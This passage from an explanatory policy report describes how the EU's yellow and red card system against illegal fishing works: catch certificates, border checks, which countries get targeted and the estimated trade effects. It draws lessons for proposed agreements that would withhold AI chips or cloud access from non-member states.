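# EU yellow and red cards against illegal fishing, and what they show about threats to withhold AI chips or cloud access

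## What the EU cards are and why AI treaty designers might study them

The European Union uses a card system to press other countries to act against illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives a "yellow card" to a country whose fishing controls it finds too weak. If the country does not improve, the Commission can issue a "red card", and the EU then refuses fish caught by that country's vessels. The system is based on Council Regulation (EC) No 1005/2008, the IUU Regulation, which entered into force on 1 January 2010. The Commission issued the first yellow cards in 2012 and has since used them on 28 countries, including large seafood exporters such as Thailand and small island states such as Kiribati and Comoros.

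### IUU fishing and the states that should prevent it

Fishing is illegal when a vessel breaks the rules that apply to it in the waters where it is working. It is unreported when the crew or owner omits the catch from required reports or falsifies them. It is unregulated when no rules cover the area or bind the vessel. A typical case of unregulated fishing is a vessel from a country that never joined the area's regional fisheries body, the treaty organisation that sets fishing rules for a stretch of sea or for a species such as tuna. A country that has not joined a given agreement is called a non-party.

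The EU took its definition of illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing from a 2001 plan of action by the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency. According to a Commission text in EUbusiness' *Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) fishing in general and in Cameroon* (2023), the term covers fishing without a valid licence, in a closed area or season, or with prohibited gear. It also covers falsifying a vessel's identity and obstructing inspectors.

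The flag state, the country where a vessel is registered and whose flag it flies, has the main duty to prevent all this. Other governments have little power to board a foreign vessel on the high seas or punish its owner, so if the flag state doesn't act, usually nobody does.

Flag states fail to control their vessels for different reasons. Some are poor and lack patrol boats, inspectors or a working vessel monitoring system (VMS), which uses on-board equipment to report vessels' positions to the authorities. Others have little motive to try, because their registers earn fees from vessels that may never visit their ports, and a strict register risks losing customers to a lax one. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)171* (2024), a report on how the IUU Regulation has worked, describes such "flags of convenience" as an obstacle to flag-state control and a subject of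 the Commission's talks with several countries.

Cameroon, for example, kept registering fishing vessels after its yellow card without showing that it could monitor them, especially outside its own waters. According to the Commission text in EUbusiness, one of the newly registered vessels was already on a list of known illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing vessels.

Some owners who seek out weak registers are European. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *The European Union can curb illegal fishing by closing vessel registration loopholes* (2026) cites a study by the conservation group Oceana that found EU citizens and companies own at least 105 large fishing vessels at high risk of IUU fishing. These owners use hidden ownership structures and dubious registrations, some of them in countries under a yellow card. Pew and Oceana campaign together on the issue, and "high risk" is Oceana's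 classification, not proof that a vessel fished illegally. The cards put only indirect pressure on these owners, because the threat is aimed at the flag state and an owner can move a vessel to another flag.

### Why the EU acted through its market

The EU tries to improve control of fishing through regional fisheries bodies, but most of them decide by consensus, so a single reluctant member can block a measure. In a June 2026 staff document, the European Commission conceded that individual members such as the EU "have limited leverage to obtain certain outcomes" there. Its example was the Antarctic fisheries body, where EU proposals for two new marine protected areas again failed to win agreement. The Commission's 2024 report also describes growing resistance in these bodies to tighter controls and to disclosure of who really owns a vessel.

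The EU can set import rules without the exporting country's consent, and it is the world's largest import market for fishery products. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which has campaigned since 2014 for strict use of the EU's law against illegal fishing, describes the law's aim as using "the union's market power to reform world fisheries". The Commission describes the aim more modestly, saying that a big buyer has a responsibility to keep illegal catch off its market. It also gives a domestic reason, which is that IUU (illegal, unreported and unregulated) fishing undercuts fishers who obey the rules.

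It is uncertain how much illegally caught fish the EU was buying before 2010. The usual estimate is 500,000 tonnes a year, worth EUR 1.1 billion. Oceana's *The impact of the EU IUU Regulation on seafood trade flows* repeats this figure, citing an EU summary of the legislation but not explaining how the figure was calculated. Illegal catch is missing from the records, and worldwide estimates also differ widely. Pew's estimate is up to 23.5 billion US dollars a year, or up to one in five fish sold, while The Fish Site's *EU Lifts Guinea's 'Red Card' After Improvements in Fighting Illegal Fishing* gives about 10 billion. The 500,000-tonne figure helped to justify the law, but it is best read as an order of magnitude and is too uncertain to serve as a baseline for measuring whether the law reduced illegal imports.

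### What each card does

A yellow card is a formal warning that the Commission may identify a state as non-cooperating. It opens a dialogue with an agreed action plan but bans nothing. When the Commission warned Senegal in 2024, it noted in *Commission notifies Senegal of need to step up fight* that the decision did not yet affect trade. A red card identifies the state as non-cooperating and closes the EU market to wild marine fish caught by its vessels. Customs authorities must then refuse the fish even if it arrives with a catch certificate, the flag-state document required for marine fish to enter the EU. Listing is a later decision by the Council, where the governments of EU member states vote, to put the red-carded state on a list of non-cooperating countries. Listing forbids EU companies to buy fishing vessels from the state, move their own vessels to its flag or fish jointly with its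 fleet. Since 9 January 2024, it has also barred the state's fishing vessels from EU ports and forbidden EU nationals to own, manage or operate them.

The Commission can withdraw a yellow card itself, but removing a state from the list requires a Council decision. Either step lifts the card, and officials informally call it a green card.

Accounts differ on when the ban begins. The European Commission's general web page, *Illegal fishing*, puts it after the listing. The 2024 report ties it to the red card, and practice matches the report. When the Commission gave Cameroon a red card on 5 January 2023, it announced that member states would refuse the country's fish from then on, though the Council did not list Cameroon until February. The Commission can therefore close the market before the member states have voted.

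### The tally in late 2026

In January 2023 the Commission counted 27 procedures since 2012 and seven red cards, four of them still unresolved. It issued an eighth red card, to Trinidad and Tobago, on 25 September 2023, which World Fishing reported in *Trinidad and Tobago red-carded for illegal fish failings*. The Council took up the listing that November. The number of procedures stayed at 27 because Trinidad and Tobago already had a yellow card, then rose to 28 when Senegal received one in May 2024.

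By August 2018, the Commission had withdrawn eleven yellow cards, which had been in place for 10 to 43 months, and three red-carded countries had come off the list, according to an updated overview by European Parliament researchers Popescu and Chahri (2017). The Commission lifted Thailand's yellow card in January 2019 (EUbusiness, *EU lifts Thailand's 'yellow card' for illegal fishing*, 2019) and Taiwan's that June. The latest withdrawal on record is Kiribati's, in December 2020 (Agence Europe, *EU lifts Kiribati's yellow card following its efforts to fight illegal fishing*).

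| Cards since 2012 | Number |
|---|---|
| Countries that have received a yellow card | 28 |
| Yellow cards lifted without a red card | 14 |
| Yellow cards in force | 8 |
| Red cards issued | 8 |
| Red cards lifted | 3 |
| Red cards in force | 5 |

The cards lifted and the cards in force add up to 30, two more than the number of countries, because Ghana and Panama each received a second yellow card. The Commission had withdrawn Panama's first in 2014 and Ghana's in 2015. The five countries under a red card are Cambodia, Cameroon, Comoros, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago.

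The official figures for cards in force are from the end of 2024. The Commission's document of June 2026 repeats them and mentions no later card or withdrawal, although a little-reported country's status may have changed. Vietnam's yellow card, issued in 2017, was still in force in the autumn of 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam targets EC's IUU fishing 'yellow card' removal as top political priority* (2026) reported that in October Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung called its removal a particularly important political task for the rest of the year. In early December, Báo ảnh Việt Nam's *Key Tasks to Fully Address IUU Fishing Violations* (2026) reported that the agriculture and environment ministry was still urging coastal provinces to fix the faults the Commission had found. So a warning that bans nothing can hold a government's attention at a high level for nine years, though the government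 may still not satisfy the Commission.

### Recruitment pressure and what it can win

The cards are a form of recruitment pressure, meaning a threat to withhold something valuable from a state until it accepts a set of rules or joins an agreement. The strength of the threat depends on leverage, which is what the state would still lose after finding other buyers or suppliers. Leverage can be close to zero. When Cameroon received its red card, it was exporting no fish to the EU because it had never met the EU's sanitary standards, so the import ban stopped no existing trade. The other measures that came with the listing were more likely to hurt, because they made Cameroon's flag less useful to European vessel owners.

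A state that gives in to such a threat may change its domestic law, join a treaty or change what happens at sea, and it can do any one of these without the others. Outsiders can easily confirm new laws and treaty accessions, because governments publish them. Changes in conduct are harder to confirm, because someone has to watch the vessels, check the landings and see whether offenders pay their fines, and keep doing so after the EU lifts the card.

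Ghana shows how hard it is to tell whether the cards work. In 2018 Pew, a campaign partner, credited them with a drop in large-scale illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing there and relayed local fishermen's reports of their best catches in 25 years. Neither claim was backed by measurements over time. In 2021 the Commission gave Ghana a second yellow card.

The Commission uses the cards mainly to change a country's domestic law and conduct. According to its 2024 report, it seeks in the dialogues national laws that match the country's existing international obligations, better monitoring of the country's own vessels and of foreign vessels in its waters, and penalties heavy enough to deter. The main difficulty, according to the report, is getting political support in the partner country, both for rewriting the rules and for applying them.

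Treaty accession plays a smaller part. The IUU Regulation directs the Commission to consider whether a country has ratified the main fisheries treaties, so joining one can help a state's case. The Commission also promotes the Port State Measures Agreement, an FAO treaty under which countries close their ports to vessels engaged in IUU fishing, but it does so largely through diplomacy and funding. Between 2020 and 2023, the EU was the principal donor to the FAO programme that helps countries carry out the treaty. A carded state does not have to join any group created by the EU.

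Designers of AI agreements face the accession problem more directly. Some draft agreements would have members deny AI chips to countries that haven't joined, and a similar threat could cover cloud access. AI chips are specialised processors that developers use to train and run large AI models. Cloud access lets a country use these chips without owning any, by renting computing power in someone else's data centre over the internet.

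The draft AI treaties have no track record, so their designers might learn from the EU's cards. For more than a decade, the EU has used a settled procedure and access to its large market to press other countries to change. Some reformed, some relapsed and some barely moved. The EU threatens to stop buying, whereas a group of chip-producing states would threaten to stop selling. The group would also want countries to sign a treaty, as well as improve their laws and conduct. Whether the card procedure would still work with these differences has to be settled step by step, starting with whether the group could enforce a ban at all.

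## Making a ban enforceable: catch certificates and border checks

A country can enforce a ban only if its border officials can recognise the banned goods. For AI chips and cloud access, that would mean tracking chips and customers. For fish, officials need to know which country's vessel made the catch, which they cannot tell by looking at a frozen fillet. The European Court of Auditors' *EU action to combat illegal fishing* (2022) reports that before 2010, EU countries checked whether imported fish was legal only under some regional schemes. The IUU Regulation closed this gap by requiring a catch certificate for nearly all wild marine fish.

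The certificate shows officials which fish a red card bans. But the flag state vouches for the catch, so its stamp proves little if it doesn't control its vessels. This helps to explain why the EU needs cards.

### One consignment from vessel to port

Suppose a vessel from country A catches tuna, a cannery in country B processes it, and an importer in Spain buys the cans. Country A, the vessel's flag state, must already have told the European Commission which of its authorities validates catch certificates. By its 2024 report, the Commission had received such notifications from 93 non-EU countries. Member states cannot accept certificates from any other flag state.

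The exporter fills in the certificate, and the vessel's master or licence holder signs for the catch. According to the European Commission's *What is new in the EU catch certification scheme* (2025), the current form must state the vessel's identity and gear, the fishing dates, the species and weight of the catch, whose waters it came from, and which conservation rules applied there. Country A's authority then validates the form and becomes answerable for the claim that the catch was legal.

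The cannery adds a processing statement, which links the cans to the certificate by recording three weights: the fish landed, the fish the cannery used and the fish in the finished product. Country B's authority endorses the statement. Until January 2026, only processors outside the flag state needed this document. Now processors in the flag state need it too, unless they only freeze or pack the fish. If traders split the cargo in another non-EU country on the way, the authorities there must confirm for each part that nobody has altered it.

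The Spanish importer normally submits the papers at least three working days before the fish arrives. Officials check that the certificate is complete and validated, that country A has no red card and that the vessel is not on the EU's IUU vessel list. They also compare the species and quantities on the certificate with those on the processing statement.

If something looks doubtful, national authorities must investigate further. They can ask for fishing licences, inspect the fish or question the flag state, and they must refuse the consignment if they get no relevant answer. Austria, France and Poland told the Commission that some flag states had confirmed that a certificate was valid but declined to send supporting documents.

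Member states rarely refuse consignments. In 2019, they received about 285,000 catch certificates and refused 29 consignments, or roughly one for every 10,000 certificates. The Commission's 2024 report gives 93 refusals, alongside about 400,000 certificates for 2020 and 2021. These figures could mean that exporters rarely send illegal fish or that officials rarely spot it. When inspectors boarded foreign vessels landing directly in EU ports in 2019, they found infringements in 11 percent of cases, mostly breaches of reporting duties. But most imports arrive on cargo ships, so EU inspectors never see the vessel that caught the fish.

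### What a red card leaves untouched

Annex I of the IUU Regulation exempts some products from catch certificates. According to Oceana's study of trade flows, these include freshwater fish and farmed fish raised from fry or larvae. A country that mainly exports farmed shrimp would lose little from a red card, even if it controlled its trawlers badly.

The ban also covers only fish caught by vessels flying the red-carded country's flag, wherever the fish is processed or packed. This is true even if the Commission carded the country for failing as a coastal, port or processing state. The auditors describe Thailand as a major hub for tuna processing. If the Commission had given Thailand a red card, Thai canneries could still have supplied the EU with tuna caught by other countries' vessels.

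An owner who moves a vessel off a red-carded country's register can sell to the EU again once the new flag state certifies the catch. Foreign vessels can also keep fishing in the red-carded country's waters and selling that fish to the EU. The auditors call this a loophole and note that there is no basis in international law for preventing either practice.

A valid certificate also shows only that the vessel obeyed the rules in force. If a coastal state sets no limits on overfishing, the catch from its waters counts as legal.

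### False papers and mixed fish

Until 2026, the scheme relied mostly on paper certificates. Norway, the United States and the United Kingdom sent electronic certificates, but importers of fish from most other countries submitted scans of stamped and signed forms. The auditors warned that these forms are easier to forge than digitally signed ones.

Importers could also use a genuine certificate more than once. Member states had no shared database of certificates, so a trader with a certificate for 100 tonnes could import 100 tonnes through Rotterdam and another 100 tonnes through Marseille.

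Uncertified fish is harder to spot when it passes through a processing plant, because whole fish goes in and fillets or cans come out. Suppose a plant turns 100 tonnes of certified fish into 40 tonnes of fillets but declares 50. It can then add 10 tonnes of fillets from uncertified fish, and only an official who knows the normal yield for that species is likely to notice. To prevent this, NOAA Fisheries' guidance for American exporters, *European Union Certification Requirements*, calls for records that show a clear balance between incoming fish and finished product, and forbids processors to mix in fish that has no valid catch document. Outside the EU, the processing country has to enforce such rules, and its authorities may be no stricter than the flag state's.

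### Moving imports to easier ports

The IUU Regulation makes the member state of destination responsible for the checks, even if the fish enters the EU elsewhere. Once one member state has accepted a consignment, the importer can sell it anywhere in the EU. Traders therefore have a reason to look for the least demanding authority, a practice the auditors call "control shopping". They compared four member states and found that the checks differed.

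| Member state | IT systems | Scope and quality of checks | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | High | High | Automated risk analysis; specialist investigators examine certificates with errors |
| France | Medium | High | Frequent questions to flag states; occasional DNA tests |
| Denmark | Low | Medium | Paper forms logged in a spreadsheet; two "low-risk" countries exempt, so only a quarter of imports checked |
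| Sweden | Medium | Low | One "low-risk" country with over 80 percent of imports exempt; no questions to flag states |

Exempting a low-risk supplier can be a sensible use of inspectors' time, but Sweden made only basic checks on a sample of the rest. Hungary, Romania and Slovakia also asked no flag state for further information between 2016 and 2019. Across the EU, member states reported checking about 64 percent of certificates in some way. That figure is uncertain because member states used different approaches and did not report their checks uniformly, as the European Commission acknowledged in its *Reply to MAC Letter on volume of catch certificates* (2022).

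The best evidence that imports moved in response comes from the trade-flow study, which Victoria Mundy wrote in 2018 for Oceana and three other campaign groups. Mundy used the import volumes that the 28 member states reported to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for 2005 to 2016. The study compared imports from carded countries only, before and after the IUU Regulation took effect and before and after each card. Where a member state's imports jumped, Mundy also checked its trade with the rest of the EU to see whether the fish had stayed there or moved on.

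Italy reported sudden increases or isolated peaks in imports around the time of the yellow card for eight of the 13 carded countries that were authorised to export to the EU. Most involved tuna and swordfish. Italian sales to other member states also rose in some cases, which suggests that traders were using Italy as an entry point. In the other cases, Italian consumers may have bought the fish.

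Trade between Spain and Portugal gives stronger evidence of rerouting. In at least four cases, Portugal's imports from a carded country rose as Spain's fell. For some products, including swordfish, Portugal's sales to Spain also increased, so the fish was probably still reaching Spanish buyers through Portugal. After Thailand's yellow card, the Netherlands imported more processed tuna from Thailand while Germany and Spain imported less. Dutch sales of processed tuna to both countries then grew.

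Mundy did not claim to have isolated the cause. Tariffs, health alerts and exchange rates also affect trade, and the data cannot show whether any of the fish was illegal. The study's sponsors were also campaigning for uniform checks. Diversion is still a reasonable explanation for the Portuguese case, because the auditors later rated Spain's checks highly, while Portugal reported making only basic ones in 2019. However, the auditors' evidence comes from a few years after the shift.

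### The CATCH system

CATCH is the Commission's central database for catch certificates and the documents that go with them. It became available in 2019, but no member state used it. Officials in the four countries the auditors examined saw little value in joining unless everyone did. The EU solved this by making CATCH compulsory for importers and national authorities from 10 January 2026.

The system keeps a running total of the weight used under each certificate, so importers can no longer claim the same 100 tonnes in two countries. This requires weights from every processing stage, which is one reason the EU extended the requirement for processing statements to plants in the flag state. Member states must now apply common EU criteria to identify risky consignments, whereas previously they could choose their own. A link that will send each import decision automatically to customs is due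 by January 2028.

CATCH does much less about false information at the source. Use is optional for non-EU exporters and authorities. If they stay on paper, the EU importer types the details into CATCH and uploads a scan. If the flag state issues its certificate on paper, the processing country must also use paper, even if its own authorities have joined the system. Officials can use the database to spot a certificate that importers have used twice, but not to check whether a captain reported the right fishing area.

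### Delays and exemptions in 2026

The new form requires details on each vessel, which caused trouble for some well-regulated exporters. Seven of them, including Norway, Canada and the United States, had used special templates under agreements that ended when CATCH became compulsory. The EU allowed six months to phase in some of the new requirements, such as the signature of each vessel's master or licence holder.

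Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Update regarding the European Union's catch certification scheme* explains why that signature was a problem. Canada issues certificates at the point of export, when a shipment may contain fish from many boats, and in busy seasons exporters can't collect every signature in time. So Canada let fishers authorise their buyers to sign for them. This keeps trade moving but weakens the rule, which was meant to have the harvester verify the catch.

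Alaska had a similar problem on a larger scale. Collecting vessels there routinely pool fish from many small boats before delivering it to a plant. Under strict enforcement, one shipment could need about 3,000 vessel-linked records, according to Expana, a market analysis firm. In July the EU let American exporters keep using their old certificate until 30 November. Expana credits the extension to sustained lobbying by seafood groups on both sides of the Atlantic.

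Officials and trade groups disagree about how much legal trade the system disrupted. China Daily reported that in January a Commission official said there was "no evidence" that it was blocking imports and pointed to 3,530 declarations already made. *US urges EU CATCH reforms* (Strong, 2026) reported that by September, American trade groups were citing about 600 tonnes of US seafood held in Denmark and documentation problems that affected about 16,000 tonnes of Alaskan seafood shipped through the Netherlands.

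In an autumn survey by Alaska's seafood marketing agency, 94 percent of responding exporters said CATCH had caused disruption and extra costs. Three quarters had sent products elsewhere or were considering it (Ohlemeier 2026, *Survey*). The agency was lobbying for looser rules, and its published summary gives percentages without saying how many companies responded. The survey is better evidence that the problem was common among those exporters than of how much less fish reached Europe.

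In early December the Commission extended some of the transitional arrangements again, with phased deadlines into 2027. Seafood Europe, the association of EU seafood processors and traders, welcomed the extra time in a statement (Ohlemeier 2026, *Seafood Europe Welcomes CATCH Extension But Warns Structural Issues Remain*). It argued that better software would not be enough, because some of the required information does not match how legitimate fisheries work, and that such rules could encourage inaccurate reporting. The association has an interest in lighter paperwork, but the risk is real because an exporter who cannot trace each fish to a boat may be tempted to guess.

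## Choosing which states to warn and estimating what the threat would cost them

Catch certificates show customs officers which country's vessels caught the fish, but the Commission first has to decide which countries to threaten. The choice matters because some exporters depend on European buyers and others could easily do without them. The IUU Regulation's criteria cover a country's conduct but not how much fish it sells to the EU, so the Commission can threaten a country that has almost nothing to lose.

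### The criteria in Article 31

Under Article 31 of the current regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024), the Commission may identify a country as non-cooperating if it fails in its duties under international law as a "flag, port, coastal or market State". So a country can get a card for letting foreign vessels fish illegally in its waters or land illegal catch in its ports, even if its own fleet obeys the rules.

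The Commission must look mainly at what the country has done about repeated, documented IUU fishing and about illegal catch reaching its market. It must also consider:

- whether the country responds when the Commission asks it to investigate a case
- whether its penalties are heavy enough to take away the profit from illegal fishing
- how serious and long-standing the IUU fishing is
- what the authorities can realistically do, if it is a developing country
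- whether it has joined the main fisheries treaties and regional fisheries bodies, or has undermined their rules

Article 31 gives these points no weights and sets no threshold. The Commission may use catch data, trade statistics, vessel registers and any other relevant information. It can treat two countries with similar records differently and still defend both decisions under the article. (Whether this could amount to unlawful discrimination is a separate question of trade law.)

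The Commission publishes its reasons when it warns a country, but no official summary exists. For Pew's *New Analysis Highlights Common Failures in Fight Against Illegal Fishing*, four campaign groups read 20 decisions from 2012 to 2015. They repeatedly found the same faults: gaps in national law, weak control over vessels, poor conservation rules, failure to cooperate with regional fisheries bodies, and poor tracing of fish through processing plants.

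Outsiders can learn from these decisions why a country got a card, but they have no equivalent for countries that the Commission examined and left alone. *An Opaque Blacklist*, a book chapter on the regulation, mainly criticizes the lack of transparency in how the Commission identifies countries.

### Which states have received cards

| Region | Recipients of a yellow card since 2012 |
|---|---|
| Africa (8) | Cameroon, Comoros, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Togo |
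| Asia (7) | Cambodia, Philippines, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Taiwan, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (7) | Belize, Curaçao, Ecuador, Panama, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Trinidad and Tobago |
| Pacific (6) | Fiji, Kiribati, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands, Tuvalu, Vanuatu |

Most of these are developing countries, and many are small islands. The main exceptions, South Korea and Taiwan, are rich economies with large fleets that fish far from home.

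*A Carding System as an Approach to Increasing the Economic Risk* (Sumaila 2019) ranks the 50 countries and territories that sold the most fish to the EU, the United States and Japan between 2010 and 2014. Five of the top 20 have received a yellow card: Thailand, Ecuador, Vietnam, South Korea and the Philippines. Sixteen of the 28 yellow-card recipients are not in the top 50.

Almost all red cards have gone to small exporters. Of the eight countries that have received one, only Sri Lanka is among the top 50 exporters, and it is in the lower half. This could be because large exporters have more to lose and can afford better controls, so they reform in time to avoid one, or because the Commission is reluctant to cut off a supplier that European processors need.

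IUU Watch, a site run by campaign groups, describes Trinidad and Tobago's red card as a signal to other countries. A ban on a small exporter shows that the EU carries out its threats, but a large exporter might conclude that the EU bans only small ones.

### Why China has no card

China has the world's largest distant-water fleet, meaning vessels that fish far from their home coast, but it has never received a card. The European Parliament objected to this in a 2023 resolution, *Implications of Chinese fishing operations for EU fisheries and the way forward*, which passed by 573 votes to 11, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on China to take action*.

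The resolution cites an index of IUU fishing in which China had the worst score of 152 coastal states in both 2019 and 2022. It also lists reports of Chinese vessels fishing without licences, taking protected species and switching off their tracking equipment. Estimates of China's distant-water fleet ranged from 2,900 to 16,966 vessels. Parliament wanted the same zero tolerance for every country, whatever its size.

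Two councils through which the fishing industry and campaign groups advise the Commission asked in 2022 why China had no yellow card. They wanted the Commission to publish its assessment of China against Article 31 and to avoid double standards. In later advice, LDAC and MAC (2025) named China and Russia, which also has no card, among the flag states with the highest risk of IUU fishing. Some of the critics have a commercial interest, since the Chinese fleet competes with European vessels for fish.

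*Reply to LDAC MAC recommendations on China DWF* (Vitcheva, 2024) gives the fullest official answer. Charlina Vitcheva, who then headed the Commission's fisheries department, wrote that the Commission prefers dialogue with China, as with any other country, and that cooperation was moving in the right direction. The two sides had worked together on IUU fishing since 2011 and set up a joint working group in 2015. China had since revised its distant-water rules and given an international register details of 1,529 vessels that fish only on the high seas. It had also answered requests to investigate cases and acted against confirmed offenders.

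Dialogue without a card is normal. Vitcheva counted dialogues with about 90 countries, and fewer than a third of them have ever received a card. But the reply did not include the assessment the councils had asked for. According to the reply, the available information on China's fleet, catches and subsidies was not reliable enough, and China had still not ratified the Port State Measures Agreement. Without the assessment, nobody outside the Commission can check whether Ghana or Vietnam would have avoided a card with China's record.

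Another possible reason is that the EU has limited leverage. According to the European Parliament, it bought only about 8 percent of China's seafood exports by value in 2017 and again in 2021. Some of that fish was farmed or caught by other countries' vessels, so a red card would not have stopped it. A ban would also affect Europe, because China was its third-largest seafood supplier in 2022, with sales of EUR 1.8 billion. In 2017, China provided 39 percent of the tuna fillets that entered the EU under duty-free quotas.

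Weak leverage can't be the whole explanation, because the Commission gave Cameroon a red card when Cameroon was selling the EU no fish. Unlike Cameroon, China can retaliate. Parliament was already complaining that Chinese authorities imposed arbitrary paperwork on some European fish exporters.

Pierre Karleskind, the French member who drafted the resolution, evidently suspected the Commission of political caution. Maritimes Crimes' *European Parliament Demands Greater Transparency in China's Fishing Activities* (2023) reports that he called on the Commission to engage with China "without fearing a power struggle". No published document shows that fear of a dispute decided the matter, but the Commission would be unlikely to publish such a document.

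The United States has been more confrontational. In 2026 its fisheries agency gave China a negative certification over illegal fishing. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. malicious suppression of its distant-water fisheries* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the decision "stark political manipulation" with no basis in fact or international law. China might well respond to a yellow card the same way, at least in public.

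For now the Commission relies on border checks. In November 2025, *Imports of IUU fishery products from China*, by two Spanish members of the European Parliament (Millán Mon and Mato, 2025), cited a campaign report that illegally caught fish from China was still entering the EU. The fisheries commissioner, Kadis (2026), replied by pointing to import controls and the new CATCH database. Better checks can stop a suspicious consignment, but they put much less pressure on a government than the threat of a ban on its whole fleet.

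Parliament's resolution also suggested that the EU and its allies look into issuing cards jointly. By Sumaila's figures, China sold about 2.1 billion US dollars' worth of fish a year to the EU between 2010 and 2014, and 7.7 billion a year to the EU, the United States and Japan combined.

### Sumaila's index of economic risk

Sumaila wanted to know which countries an EU red card would hurt, and how much difference it would make if the United States and Japan had cards too. The index combines three ratios for each exporting country:

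- F is fish exports to the EU divided by the country's fish exports to the whole world.
- P is fish exports to the EU divided by its exports of all products.
- G is fish exports to the EU divided by its gross domestic product (GDP).

The formula is:

Risk = (1 × F) + (2 × P) + (3 × G)

The score runs from 0 to 6. GDP gets the largest weight because a country that earns much of its income from European fish buyers is more vulnerable than one that only sends them most of its fish. Sumaila assumed the weights of 1, 2 and 3 without basing them on data.

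Seychelles has the highest score under an EU-only scheme. It sent 87.7 percent of its fish exports to the EU, and those sales made up 58.4 percent of all its exports and 24.1 percent of its GDP. Its score is 0.877 + (2 × 0.584) + (3 × 0.241), or about 2.77. The score rises to 3.10 when the United States and Japan are included.

Most of the 20 countries that score highest for dependence on the EU are small economies, such as the Maldives and Mauritius. Only two of the 20, Senegal and Ghana, have ever received a card, so the Commission has evidently not chosen its targets by dependence. None of the world's ten largest exporters to the EU, the United States and Japan is among the 20. Three quarters of the EU's 20 biggest suppliers also traded substantially with the United States or Japan, and could send more fish there if Europe closed its market.

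Sumaila concluded from this that an EU-only scheme could push some countries to act but would do very little about illegal fishing worldwide. The first claim follows more directly from the data than the second, because Sumaila measured trade and had no data on illegal fishing. A large exporter such as Norway is not necessarily a large source of illegal catch.

The index has other weaknesses. It counts farmed and freshwater fish, most of which a red card doesn't affect, so landlocked Kazakhstan, Moldova and Macedonia appear among the 20 countries most at risk. Iceland's published score of 0.775 can be reproduced only if its F is zero, even though it was selling the EU about $1.3 billion of fish a year. Sumaila seems to have counted a ratio as zero for any country outside the top 20 on that ratio, which understates the risk for some large exporters.

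Adding the United States and Japan raises the scores because the sales at risk grow while the country's total exports and GDP stay the same, but the size of the increase is less clear. Sumaila reports that Canada, Chile and Russia would join the high-risk group, and that the number of top-50 exporters in the group would double from 11 to 22. But the group includes only the 20 countries with the highest scores, and the published list for all three markets includes Russia but not Canada or Chile.

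The trade values are a better guide. Thailand sold about $1.05 billion of fish a year to the EU and $4.42 billion to the three markets together. A joint ban would have put about four times as much of its trade at risk and removed two obvious alternative buyers. States planning to threaten to withhold AI chips would have the same reason to bring in other major suppliers first.

Pew funded the project behind the study. Sumaila also noted that a red card can end fishing by EU vessels in the carded country's waters, a cost that the index leaves out. A member state such as Spain might therefore want to block a red card to protect its own fleet.

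### How far exports fell after a card

The index estimates a country's potential losses. For countries that actually received cards, *Economic impacts of the European Union carding system on global fish trade* (Kim and Lim, 2024) estimates that exports of fishery products to the EU fell by an average of 23 percent after a yellow card and 83 percent after a red card.

Kim and Lim used a structural gravity model. Gravity models predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies and barriers such as distance and tariffs. The structural version also accounts for how easily each country can trade with everyone else, because an exporter with few other outlets will sell more to the EU than its size and distance alone would suggest. Economists then estimate how far trade with a carded country falls below the level the model predicts.

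To make the results easier to compare with ordinary trade barriers, Kim and Lim converted them into tariffs. A yellow card cut trade as much as a 5 percent tariff would, and a red card as much as a 43 percent tariff. The conversion depends on the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers react to a higher price. With an elasticity of 5, a price rise of 1 percent cuts purchases by about 5 percent. The usual formula is:

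Share of trade that remains = 1 ÷ (1 + tariff)^elasticity

After a yellow card, 77 percent of trade remains. Putting 0.77 and a tariff of 0.05 into the formula gives an elasticity of about 5.4. The red-card figures, 0.17 and 0.43, give about 5.0. Rounding explains the difference, since an elasticity of exactly 5 yields tariffs of 5.4 and 42.5 percent. The two tariff figures are therefore the same trade losses expressed in another unit, and they would change a good deal with a different elasticity:

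| Elasticity | Tariff equal to a yellow card | Tariff equal to a red card |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 81% |
| 5 | 5% | 43% |
| 8 | 3% | 25% |

Although a red card is a ban, 17 percent of the trade survives, and exempt products such as farmed fish probably account for much of that. The 17 percent is an average across a handful of mostly small exporters, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen to a large one.

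The drop after a yellow card needs more explanation, because the warning bans nothing. An importer who signs a contract months ahead has to consider that the EU may issue a red card before the fish arrives. Customs officers may also check the paperwork more closely, and supermarkets may not want to explain to customers why they stock fish from a country under warning.

Kim and Lim's 23 percent is best read as the fall that accompanied a yellow card, and how much of it the card itself caused is uncertain. The bad publicity that led to the card might have driven buyers away anyway, and a government that responds by tightening its controls may reduce the catch for a while.

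*Effects of the EU's Carding System for IUU Fishing*, an earlier study from Ewha Womans University in Seoul, reached a similar result with simpler statistical methods. It used trade data from 2004 to 2020 for 26 carded countries and found that cards reduced trade, red cards most of all. It did not account for the other big buyers, the United States, Japan and China. Carded countries might have made up lost European sales elsewhere, so neither this study nor Kim and Lim's shows how much income those countries lost overall.

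American data give some evidence on market power. The US Seafood Import Monitoring Program does not issue cards, but it requires importers to document where and how certain species were caught. Because the government phased it in product by product, economists could compare products before and after the rules applied to them, with products not yet covered as a control group. Using a gravity model and import data from 2015 to 2023, they found that the programme reduced the quantity and value of imports and raised prices per unit, and that these effects grew over time.

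The effects were stronger where the United States had more market power over exporters. This fits Sumaila's argument that a big buyer's rules matter most to sellers with few other buyers. The evidence on targeting was weaker, because imports from countries with high IUU risk fell more sharply in only some comparisons. Paperwork alone evidently reduced trade, some of it probably legal.

### What a ban would cost Vietnam

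Vietnam has many buyers besides the EU, so it is a good test of how much exposure and leverage can differ. The World Bank's *A Trade-Based Analysis of the Economic Impact of Non-Compliance* (2021) estimates that a red card would cost Vietnam's seafood industry about $480 million a year. Two of the three people who prepared the report worked for Vietnam's association of seafood exporters, which also supplied much of the data.

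The estimate has two parts:

- Wild-caught seafood accounts for 387 million dollars, the full value of Vietnam's sales to the EU in 2019. Tuna made up about 140 million of this.
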